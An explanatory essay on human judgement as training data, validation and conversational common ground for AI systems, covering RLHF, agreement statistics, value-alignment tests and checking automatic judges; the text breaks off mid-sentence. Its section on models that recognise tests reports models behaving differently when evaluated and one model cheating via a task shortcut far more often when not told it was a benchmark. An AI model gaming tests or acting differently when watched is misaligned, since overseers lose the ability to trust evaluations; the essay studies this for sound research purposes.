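# Human judgement as a continuing check on AI systems and a source of common ground with their users

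## Three uses of human judgement: training, checking and reaching common ground

People judge what AI systems do when they rate an answer, pick the better of two drafts, correct a mistake or approve a plan. These judgements are best known as training data, which developers use to change how a system behaves. Developers can also use them to check whether a trained system learned what they wanted, and a system and its user can use them to reach a shared understanding of what each of them means.

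Suppose a travel assistant is a language model that can find and pay for flights. A user asks for "a quick trip to Rome". The assistant books a flight out on Friday, with a change in Frankfurt, and a return on Saturday night. The user replies, "No, I meant quick to get there. I want to stay the week."

The developer can store that sentence with the corrected booking and train on the pair. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines corrective feedback similarly. A person sees imperfect behaviour and supplies an improved version, which is then treated as the better of the two. Used this way, the correction is a training signal. It changes the system's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so it affects everyone who later asks for something quick.

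Suppose the developer instead keeps the sentence out of training and groups it with a few hundred other recent requests to count how often users had to correct a booking. The count doesn't change the assistant's behaviour, but it helps the developer assess it. This is validation, which means checking learned behaviour with judgements that are not used in training.

Neither use helps the user, who still has a ticket home on Saturday. The assistant can help by replying "Direct flight on Friday, back the Friday after?" and rebooking once the user says yes. The two then have common ground about this trip, even if the developer never sees the exchange.

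A single sentence of human judgement can serve all three purposes, but each has different requirements. Training needs a great many judgements and can tolerate some careless ones. Checking needs judgements that the developer has not trained on, because training a system to match them makes them a weaker check. Timing matters most for common ground, since a user's judgement is far more useful before the assistant acts, for example by making a payment, than afterwards.

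### What training on human feedback leaves open

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any response a score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x depends only on the difference between their scores:

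P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developer then gradually adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly, while keeping it close to where it started. Developers use a reward model to save money. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that they want the reward to reflect human preferences but want to ask people less often. Once the language model has changed, they can also collect more comparisons from people to refine the reward model.

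All this shapes behaviour on prompts like the ones people judged. Imagine that the travel assistant's training examples all came from business travellers, who did want a short stay whenever they said "quick". An assistant that had learned "quick means a short stay" and one that had learned "work out from the context what quick means" would book the same trips and earn the same reward, so more comparisons from these travellers would not help. The two would behave differently only when someone, such as a holidaymaker, meant something else by "quick". *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains more generally that several possible reward functions can fit the training data equally well and produce different behaviour only on new cases. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal even when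 its designers specified the right one.

How training affects behaviour in new cases is hard to predict. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to show more of one trait at a time, out of 24, and measured how the other traits changed. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, which few people would have guessed. When Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to predict such side effects, its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Forecasts based on running the same training on other models did better, at 0.71. The team ran each combination once and used an automatic judge (a language model that grades outputs in place of a person), so the overall pattern is more reliable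 than any single effect.

Answering well also differs from acting well. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that much alignment training compares two written replies to one short text. An agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, works under quite different conditions. A model that people trained to give sensible travel advice may or may not use a credit card sensibly, and the paper does not settle how large the difference usually is.

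Tests before release reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees, and models increasingly detect that some tasks are tests and behave differently in them. This is a reason to keep checking after release, on the cases that users actually bring. A person need not do every check, since an automatic judge can read far more bookings than a person can, but someone has to find out whether the judge's verdicts match people's.

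### Common ground, and how much evidence is enough

AI researchers mostly borrow their account of common ground from the Stanford psychologist Herbert Clark, who was writing about conversations between people. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the participants share and believe they share. Conversational grounding is the process of adding to it.

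That work continues after the speaker has said the right sentence. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. The speaker presents something, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. From weakest to strongest, this evidence can be continued attention, a fitting next move such as an answer to a question, an "uh huh", a paraphrase, or a word-for-word repetition.

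The listener's next move can also reveal a misunderstanding. In one of the recorded British conversations that Clark and Schaefer analyse, a speaker asks who "evaluates" a property and is told that the building society's surveyor does. The speaker replies, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". The wrong answer revealed the misunderstanding, and one more turn corrected it. The Saturday ticket from Rome revealed a misunderstanding in the same way, but with worse consequences.

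In Clark's account, people in conversation aim for a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They look for positive signs of understanding, not just the absence of complaint, but they stop once they have enough, because they also try to keep their joint effort low. How much evidence they need therefore depends on the purpose. People don't repeat gossip back word for word, but in the calls to British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the telephone number that way more than 70% of the time; one wrong digit would have made the call useless. The two parties can also set different standards, as when a father goes on testing whether a five-year-old has understood the rules of a game long after the child is satisfied.

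The medium also changes how much effort each conversational move takes. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of two people arranging by email to meet at a restaurant. If no reply comes, one of them may phone the other, depending on how much time is left.

Clark and Brennan count among these costs the cost of a fault and the cost of repairing it, and both apply to the travel assistant. If it misunderstands the user, a draft itinerary can be fixed with one message, but a non-refundable ticket loses the user its full price. A clarifying question settles what the user wants before or during a task. "Short stay or short flight?" is clearly worth asking before the assistant pays, but may only be a nuisance before a first rough draft. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) accept that a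 system that made such moves at every turn would irritate people.

Clark's definition requires mutual belief, and it is far from settled whether a language model has beliefs of the right kind. Researchers can avoid the question by counting visible moves such as clarifying and confirming, which *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) treats as proxies for grounding. The theory also does not specify how much evidence a particular request needs, which Clark and Schaefer call an empirical issue.

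### Ways of asking

Elicitation is how someone asks for a judgement, including the question, its format, its timing and who is asked. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 141 papers and sorts human feedback along nine dimensions. It describes pairwise comparison, the standard format for training language models, as a very limited way for people to say what they want.

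One of their dimensions separates feedback that people volunteer, such as the correction about Rome, from feedback that they give on request. When feedback is optional, silence is hard to interpret, because a user who says nothing about a mediocre hotel may be content or may have given up. Asking removes some of that doubt but takes the user's time. The forms of feedback below differ mainly in how much time they take and what information they provide.

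| Form | What the person does | What it costs the person | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores one output, say from 1 to 5 | Seconds, and the effort of keeping the scale steady | How good the output seems, but not why |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two outputs | Reading both | Which is better, though both may be bad |
| Graded sample | Marks a batch of outputs against a standard | Hours, sometimes an expert's | How often the system fails, and whether an automatic judge agrees with people |
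| Test question | Poses a case that turns on what the person wants, then reads the system's answer | Thought in choosing the case, little time afterwards | Whether system and person differ on that case |
| Interview answer | Replies to an open question in their own words | Minutes of thinking and writing | Reasons, exceptions and wishes that nobody had listed |
| Approval | Allows or refuses one action before an agent takes it | Seconds, plus the interruption | Whether this action may go ahead, but little about the plan around it |
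| Checkpoint review | Examines the work at a planned point against something outside the system's own record | Minutes to hours, and enough knowledge to spot errors | Mistakes that no single action shows |

The choice of form would have mattered in the Rome case. A user who looked only at the price might well have said yes to an approval prompt reading "Pay for this flight to Rome?" An open question about what the user hoped to do there would probably have revealed the week's stay, though the answer would have taken a minute to type. A rating would have come too late to help this user, but the developer could still have used it.

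### Reading agreement figures

Checks that rest on human judgement raise an awkward question: would a second person have judged the same way? The plain percentage of agreement is a poor guide, because people who judge at random also agree some of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, written κ, which corrects for this:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p is the proportion of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each verdict.

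Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 bookings for faults. Both flag 10, both pass 70, and each flags 10 that the other passes, so they agree on 80 bookings and p = 0.80. Each flags 20 in all, so by chance they would both flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bookings and both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which makes pₑ = 0.68. Kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. The counts come from a teaching example in the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, which adds a third observer who says "no" every time. The equivalent here is a reviewer who passes every booking unread. That reviewer also agrees with the first one on 80 bookings, but their kappa is 0.

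A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. A common rule of thumb calls values up to 0.20 poor, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 good and anything higher very good. The two research teams led by Omar Shaikh reached 0.72 and 0.71 when sorting the moves people make in conversation. Both figures came after the annotators had discussed their disagreements, so they are probably higher than the same people would have reached alone.

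Kappa also falls when one verdict is rare. Two reviewers who are each right 95% of the time and err independently will agree on about 90% of bookings, whatever share of the bookings is faulty. Yet their kappa is 0.81 if half the bookings are faulty and 0.45 if one in twenty is. Serious failures of AI systems are often rare, so a middling kappa in a safety check may reflect the rarity of failures in the sample more than the quality of the reviewers. A high kappa shows only that two reviewers agree, and they can both make the same mistake.

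### How often to ask, and in what form

One argument for asking people less is cost. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* calls the collection of human data a critical bottleneck. One remedy it describes is to train several reward models and show people only the comparisons on which those models disagree most. Automatic judges also save labour, and an agent that asks fewer questions interrupts its user less.

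One argument for asking people for their judgement more often is that an AI system will meet new cases that its training doesn't cover, however many past judgements it learned from. Another is Clark and Brennan's observation that faults in conversation snowball because each turn builds on the last. An agent that misreads a request and then works alone for three hours can build many steps on that mistake.

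The argument over what form human judgement should take overlaps with the argument over how often to ask for it. Comparisons and approvals are quick to give and easy for a system to use, while an open answer provides more information but needs interpreting. A few good questions at the start might spare a user dozens of approval prompts later, but they might not if the user does not yet know what they want or if problems appear only once the work is under way.

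## A short test of whether a machine shares a person's values

It would be easier to justify asking people less often if a few well-chosen questions could replace many. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tried to design such a test. They compare it to a driving test because a person can prepare it once and then give it to any robot. They looked for the smallest set of questions that would be enough and worked out when passing proves that a robot shares the person's values.

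Brown and colleagues consider a robot that has already finished learning. Working out its goals in full would take many questions, but they want only a yes or no on whether it shares a person's values, which can take fewer.

### What counts as aligned

The robot's world consists of states, such as the squares of a grid, and actions that move the robot between them, sometimes with an element of chance. Features are numbers that describe each state. The person's reward for a state s is a weighted sum of its features:

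R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here each φ is a feature, and its weight w is how strongly the person wants or wants to avoid it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Its value in a state s, written V(s), is the total reward expected from following the policy from that state on, with later rewards counting for less.

A robot's policy π′ is ε-value aligned with the person if, in every state,

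V\*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε

V\* is the value of the best possible policy, and both values use the person's reward function. The value of the robot's policy may therefore fall short of V\* by at most ε, wherever the robot starts. Exact alignment means that ε is zero.

The robot can meet this standard with different weights from the person's, since doubling every weight, for instance, changes no decision. But every policy that is best by the robot's reward function must also be best by the person's. The word "every" excludes a robot whose weights are all zero, because all policies tie for best by its reward function, including both the person's favourite and a policy of driving into a canal.

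### How a choice rules out weights

Suppose a delivery robot's plans differ in just two features, the number of deliveries and the units of risk to bystanders. The person's true weights are (1, −2), so each delivery adds one point and each unit of risk subtracts two. A plan written (2, 1) makes two deliveries and carries one unit of risk.

The person prefers (1, 0) to (2, 1), because the safe delivery scores 1 and the riskier pair scores 2 − 2 = 0. A robot with weights (w₁, w₂) makes the same choice only if w₁ > 2w₁ + w₂, that is, if w₂ < −w₁. On a graph of the two weights, w₂ = −w₁ is a straight line through the origin, and the person's choice rules out every robot on or above it. The remaining weights form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a line or, with more features, of a flat surface.

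The person also prefers (3, 1) to (0, 0), since 3 − 2 = 1 is greater than 0. A robot shares this preference only if 3w₁ + w₂ is positive, so w₂ must be greater than −3w₁. This rules out robots so cautious that they would rather stay in the depot.

Together, the two answers restrict the weights to a wedge in which w₂ lies between −3w₁ and −w₁. Every robot in the wedge values deliveries, and for each of them one unit of risk outweighs one delivery but not three. A robot with weights (1, −1.5) passes because it scores the safe delivery at 1 and the riskier pair at 0.5, and the three deliveries at 1.5 and staying put at 0.

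The two questions settle any later choice for which every point in the wedge gives the same answer. Every robot that passes will choose four deliveries at one unit of risk over doing nothing, and will refuse a risk that brings no extra delivery. The questions don't settle choices that offer between one and three extra deliveries per extra unit of risk. Given a choice between (5, 3) and (0, 0), the person would stay put because 5 − 6 is negative, but the robot that has just passed would set off because 5 − 4.5 is positive.

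If that choice can come up at work, the test should include it. The person's answer requires w₂ to be below about −1.67w₁, and the robot now fails. The comparison of (1, 0) with (2, 1) is now redundant, because any robot that gets the other two comparisons right will also get this one right.

Brown and colleagues generalise the procedure. For a known world they list every state s, every action a that is best there by the person's reward, and every action b that is not. Each combination gives one inequality:

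w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

The robot's weights are w′, and Φ(s, a) is the total of each feature, with later amounts discounted, that the robot would collect by taking action a in state s and then following the person's best policy. A robot whose weights satisfy all the inequalities is provably exactly aligned in that world. The inequalities use > rather than ≥ because a robot that is indifferent between a and b might do b.

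A large world produces many inequalities, most of them unnecessary. The method first deletes near-duplicates. It then checks each remaining inequality in turn with linear programming, a standard way of finding the best solution under linear constraints. The check looks for weights that satisfy all the other inequalities but break this one. If there are none, the method deletes the inequality.

### Kinds of question, and a test of constant length

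Brown and colleagues call values explicit when their owner can state them as a reward function, and implicit when they can be seen only in the owner's choices. Few people could say that a unit of risk is worth exactly minus two deliveries, though most could choose between two plans. A robot's values can be just as hard to determine. The table covers the case where the person's values are explicit, and shows how the number of questions depends on what the robot can report.

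| What the robot reports | Questions needed | Can a pass prove exact alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | One | Yes |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k, the number of features | Yes |
| The value it expects from chosen states and actions | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to | Yes |
| Which of two trajectories (sequences of states) it prefers | Few, since each random comparison tends to remove a share of the remaining weights | Yes |
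| What it would do in chosen states | No finite number is enough | No |

The last row covers a robot whose workings are hidden and that may act partly at random. A robot that picks at random among four moves, one of them right, has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten questions right. But a robot that does something wrong once in a thousand decisions would pass a hundred-question test about 90% of the time.

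When the person's values are implicit too, the test has to be approximate. An algorithm shows the person pairs of trajectories, estimates the weights from their choices, and uses the estimate to pick informative new pairs. The tester then drops repeated pairs, redundant pairs, and pairs whose estimated difference in value is below ε. A robot passes if it makes the same choice as the person on every remaining pair. The person only has to make these choices once, and the test can then be used on any number of robots. However, many of the pairs compare two poor trajectories, so a robot can fail for ranking them differently from the person even though it would choose neither.

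Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can be enough, no matter how many states there are. A pass then applies to every world with the same states and reward function, even if the actions and their effects differ. The test demands a lot of the tester, who must know their own reward function, build two artificial worlds and see the robot's complete policy in each. A single "question" therefore covers every state.

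The method uses gambles between states, with the person's rewards scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In a state worth 0.6, the robot can stay for good or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to either the best state or the worst. A robot that shares the person's values stays in a test world where the chance of the best state is 0.55, and gambles in one where it is 0.65. If a rational robot chooses this way for every state, with the chances set 0.05 below and above that state's value, it must value each state within 0.05 of the person's figure. If the margin is no more than ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards, the robot's choices cannot reduce the person's reward by more than ε in any of those worlds.

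### Results on grids and a simulated road

The first trial of the tests used an island made of grid squares. The robot gained 50 points for reaching the goal, and lost 1 for each ordinary square and 50 for each water square. Two comparisons were enough for a proof. The robot had to prefer reaching the goal to wandering over more ordinary squares, and prefer crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

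They then generated random grids and robots with the wrong values. Tests that read the robot's weights or compared trajectories caught every misaligned robot. For robots that could report only their actions, the researchers tried three ways of choosing which states to ask about. All three were designed never to fail an aligned robot, so the errors to look for were misaligned robots that passed.

- States along the routes that would best teach the person's values to a learner gave almost no false passes, but took more questions.
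- States taken from the non-redundant inequalities gave a much shorter test, with some false passes.
- States where the best action was much better than the average one gave a test that kept growing with the grid, even when the values behind it were no more complicated.

The driving experiment used a simulated road, and both the person and the robot could only compare trajectories. At first, a computer with a hidden reward function played the person. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons that the simulated person had answered. Going beyond 50 comparisons added little. A robot counted as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a larger pool of over 1,000 comparisons, excluding close calls. The perfect scores therefore show that a few answers can predict many others of the same kind, but not that they predict good driving.

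With real human preferences, the test's accuracy peaked at 72%, on a set of robots chosen so that guessing would score about 50%. This was a small pilot in which the researchers supplied the preferences themselves. They judged whether each robot was truly aligned by looking at one of its trajectories and deciding whether it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores situations that sensible driving rarely reaches.

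When the tolerance ε was low, the test failed many acceptable robots because it still included comparisons on which the human answers were mostly noise. Raising ε removed those comparisons, and at about 1.0 most acceptable robots passed. Raising it further let through more additional bad robots than good ones. The 72% is the best figure across all these settings, and it counts both errors equally, although passing a dangerous driver is usually worse than failing a safe one.

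### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an action its own reward function ranks highest. This is a weaker restriction than it seems, since any behaviour is rational for a robot whose reward weights are all zero. The important assumption is that the same reward function produces both the robot's answers and its actions. A language model violates this assumption if its written answers don't match its actions as an agent.

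The person and the robot must also share a known list of features. Suppose the delivery robot has a third weight, for noise, and every plan in the test is equally quiet. The robot could pass whether that weight favours noise or penalises it. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be very complicated, including ones a neural network has learned, and that a rough approximation can still produce a useful test. They also point to robots that can detect when their features don't explain what a person tells them, and ask about the missing one. This works only if something the person says reveals the gap.

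The person's answers must also be consistent. If the person mistakenly chooses (2, 1) over (1, 0), the half-space flips and a robot with exactly the person's weights fails the test. Dropping near-ties protects against mistakes on close calls, but not against changes in the person's standards during the questioning.

*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation, credits Brown and colleagues with formally introducing the problem of testing whether a machine shares a person's values. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) explains that the driver's test matters most when the person and robot do separate jobs, because matching their reward functions is then not enough. Matching was sufficient in that paper's experiment because the person and robot had the same actions available. For language models,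 *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a range of reward functions that a model might be pursuing, tracks how the range narrows, and checks the result by using it in further training. This method doesn't assume that anyone can read off the weight a model gives each feature, but it again requires the longer task of working out the model's goals.

### Models that recognise tests

A robot that knows what the examiner wants can give the right answers without having the right values, so the proofs also depend on the robot behaving the same way in the test as in use. This is less of a problem for a driving test because, although learners take more care with an examiner in the car, the test largely measures skill.

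Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

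A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. The evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and that adding awareness made it rarer. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models sometimes said they were being tested, with little effect on what they did.

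An experiment at OpenAI may explain part of the disagreement. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but true and false descriptions of what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. An agent's beliefs about what a test measures may therefore matter more than its awareness of being tested.

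In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an opening line said that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line reduced the cheating rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The line tells the model that it is being tested and also hints at what is being measured, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's. peralice's result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

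Developers already treat a model's recognition of a test as a reason to discount the results. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, did not always put such awareness into words, so reading a model's reasoning can miss it. For Mythos 5.2, the company looked at internal activity instead and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how much, or in which direction, behaviour changed.

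In the driver's test, a robot's ability to recognise that it is being tested works like a missing feature. Suppose the delivery robot uses a risk weight of −2 whenever it detects a test and −0.5 otherwise. In the test, it matches the person on every comparison, including (5, 3) against (0, 0). At work, it chooses two deliveries with one unit of risk over one safe delivery, because 2 − 0.5 is more than 1. The inequalities are still correct, but they describe weights that the robot uses only in tests. More questions of the same kind would not reveal the difference, since both plans in every question come from a test. The test can also fail a system that behaves acceptably in use, as OpenAI's six models suggest.

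A shorter test may be easier for a robot to recognise as a test. A minimal test keeps only the comparisons that best separate good values from bad, and these can make the examiner's purpose easy to guess. A world in which every state offers a gamble between the best and worst outcomes looks even less like ordinary work. Because the same questions can be used for every robot, they could also leak into training data.

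OpenAI's *predicting llm safety before release by simulating deployment* instead starts from real conversations, with identifying details removed, and simulates how a new model would behave in them. Such tests should be harder for the model to recognise, but they lack the proof and the short list of questions. They cover only the kinds of request that users have already made, and someone or something still has to judge each reply.

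## Grading a sample of outputs to check an automatic judge

At a minute per reply, a person would need about a month of working days to grade 10,000 replies. Developers therefore give much of the work to an automatic judge, which can be a few lines of code (does the reply contain a link?) or a language model with grading instructions (is the tone polite?). The judge makes mistakes, and adding more model judges doesn't solve that. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, warns that a chain of models grading models can amplify a bias, such as a preference for fluent answers over accurate ones, while the judges still agree with each other. Developers need to know how few human grades are enough to check the judge.

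*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that uses a few minutes of a developer's grading to choose an automatic judge.

### From a few grades to a set of checks

EvalGen works on one prompt at a time, for instance a prompt that tells a model to write product descriptions for a shop.

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes criteria in plain English, such as "contains no links". The developer edits, deletes or adds criteria, and chooses whether code or a language model should test each one.
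2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A check returns pass or fail.
3. While the candidates run on all the outputs, the developer marks some outputs good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those grades, and then reports how well the whole set matches them.

The developer grades outputs during time they would otherwise spend waiting. A thumbs-down doesn't show which criterion an output failed, but EvalGen treats a thumbs-up as meaning that the output met all of them, so a check that fails an output with a thumbs-up drops in the ranking.

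Two numbers describe the match:

Coverage = bad outputs that at least one check fails ÷ all bad outputs

False failure rate = good outputs that at least one check fails ÷ all good outputs

Suppose the developer grades 20 descriptions and finds 8 bad and 12 good. If the checks fail 6 of the bad ones and 3 of the good ones, coverage is 75% and the false failure rate is 25%. Adding a check can't lower either number, because one failed check is enough to fail an output. EvalGen therefore combines them into one alignment score, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate, so a check that fails every output scores zero despite its perfect coverage.

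Shankar and colleagues used two tasks to compare EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that writes criteria without human input. One task was to summarise 84 conversations between doctors and patients without revealing personal details, and the other was to describe 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all of these grades, while EvalGen received only 16 per task.

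| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks kept | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

On the product task, EvalGen caught far more bad descriptions than SPADE did, with fewer than half as many checks. One of SPADE's checks searched for phrases such as "never order", whereas EvalGen had a language model check that the description stayed positive. But the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them also did the grading, so the criteria were likely to suit the grades.

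Neither tool did well enough to run unsupervised. The checks passed two thirds of the bad medical summaries and rejected almost four in ten good product descriptions. Leaked personal details were a common fault in the medical task.

When only 16 outputs are graded, it also matters which ones are chosen. In repeated trials, random samples produced checks that varied widely in quality. EvalGen instead alternates between outputs that are probably bad, based on its candidate checks, and outputs that look fine.

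### Criteria drift

The team then watched nine practitioners spend up to 40 minutes each using EvalGen to check a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Eight said the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. But the practitioners' answers on whether the finished checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

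The main reason was that participants were still unsure of their own criteria. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Another participant said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" while wondering whether "Nike" should count when the tweet had said "#Nike".

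Drift means the tool has to match grades given under different standards. More grading doesn't fix this unless the person also goes back over the early grades, as several participants did. One participant instead twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades, which made the grades look more consistent than the participant's judgement was.

Some mismatches came from the wording of a criterion. Two participants wanted no hashtags in the output, and both got a check that looked for the # character. That suited one of them, but the other wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether if it appeared only as a hashtag. Grading more outputs could not have helped, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading.

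Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria may never fully settle, though their sessions were too short to show this. They compare the problem to courts, where new cases keep testing old standards, and to teachers, who revise a marking scheme as they discover common errors and then regrade. A teacher finishes when the essays are handed back, but a deployed system keeps producing outputs, and a new model or an edited prompt can produce kinds that nobody has graded. Standards can also shift between sessions. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had to correct for this when comparing scientists' ratings from two waves.

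### Deriving criteria from comparisons

Two years later, a team that included some of EvalGen's creators tried to deal with drift by changing where the criteria come from. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a tool for scoring large sets of records, such as essays or patient notes. The user describes the task but doesn't have to list any criteria.

GPT-4.1 compares about a quarter of all possible pairs of records and gives reasons for each verdict. Attune groups the reasons into criteria. It then searches for the scores that contradict the fewest comparisons, counting a broken tie double, and writes rules describing what the records at each score have in common. The user can drag a record to a different score, edit a rule, or add and remove criteria. Attune keeps a dragged record at its new score and recalculates the other scores around it.

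Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with GEPA, a program that rewrites a scoring prompt to improve its results, and gave both the same feedback. With the scoring rubric for each dataset, Attune matched the experts' exact score for 86% of simulated casualties, 58% of essays and 62% of product search results. GEPA's prompts matched it for 78%, 41% and 56%. For the casualties, comparing records seems to have helped Attune more than learning from examples. With only a task description, it led by 60% to 36%, and adding one correct example per score raised its result only to 63%.

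Eight domain experts then tried the tool. They started by spot-checking records, and each marked between three and eight with the score they would have given. Chopra and colleagues describe this stage as establishing common ground. An emergency surgeon added age as a criterion after noticing that blood loss is more serious in a child. This was another case of criteria drift, but Attune could add the new criterion and rescore everything.

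After the first inspection, the experts rarely went back to the criteria. The list may have been good, or its plausibility may have stopped them from looking for gaps. The study can't show which explanation is right because everyone used the same version of the tool. Attune can find only criteria that matter in the records it has. Chopra and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its verdict.

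Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people who see a machine's proposal first tend to rubber-stamp it. In Dietz's prototype, an expert reads anonymised outputs and highlights or notes what matters before the model suggests any wording. The model may rephrase these notes and look for matches in other outputs, but it can't add criteria. EvalGen also lets people grade first. Only two of its nine users chose to, and both found it very useful. Another user, who had started from the suggested criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

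### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A developer who has settled on a judge usually wants to know what share of all outputs is acceptable. The judge's own pass rate is a biased answer, but a modest human sample can correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method. For a pass rate it comes down to one subtraction:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − people's rate on the shared sample)

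Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. People and the judge both grade another 200, drawn at random from the same source. The judge passes 156 and people pass 140. They disagree on 24 outputs, 20 that only the judge passes and 4 that only people pass. The judge's pass rate is therefore too high by 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points, and the corrected rate for the 10,000 outputs is 72%.

The 95% margin of error is

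1.96 × √( σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N )

Here f is the judge's verdict and Y is the person's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. σ² is a variance, n is 200 and N is 10,000. The difference f − Y is zero for 176 of the 200 outputs, so its variance is only about 0.114. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.16, but dividing by 10,000 makes that term negligible. The margin is about 4.7 points. The human sample alone would give 70%, plus or minus 6.4 points, and people would have to grade about 360 outputs to reduce that margin to 4.7.

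The gain depends on how often the judge agrees with people. If the two disagreed on 44 of the 200 outputs instead of 24, with the same net difference of 16, the corrected estimate would be slightly less precise than the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight that reduces the influence of a poor judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased at any fixed weight, and that a well-chosen weight keeps its variance no higher than that of the human grades alone.

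The correction also assumes that the shared sample resembles the outputs under test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older formula from medical screening that can cope with one kind of change:

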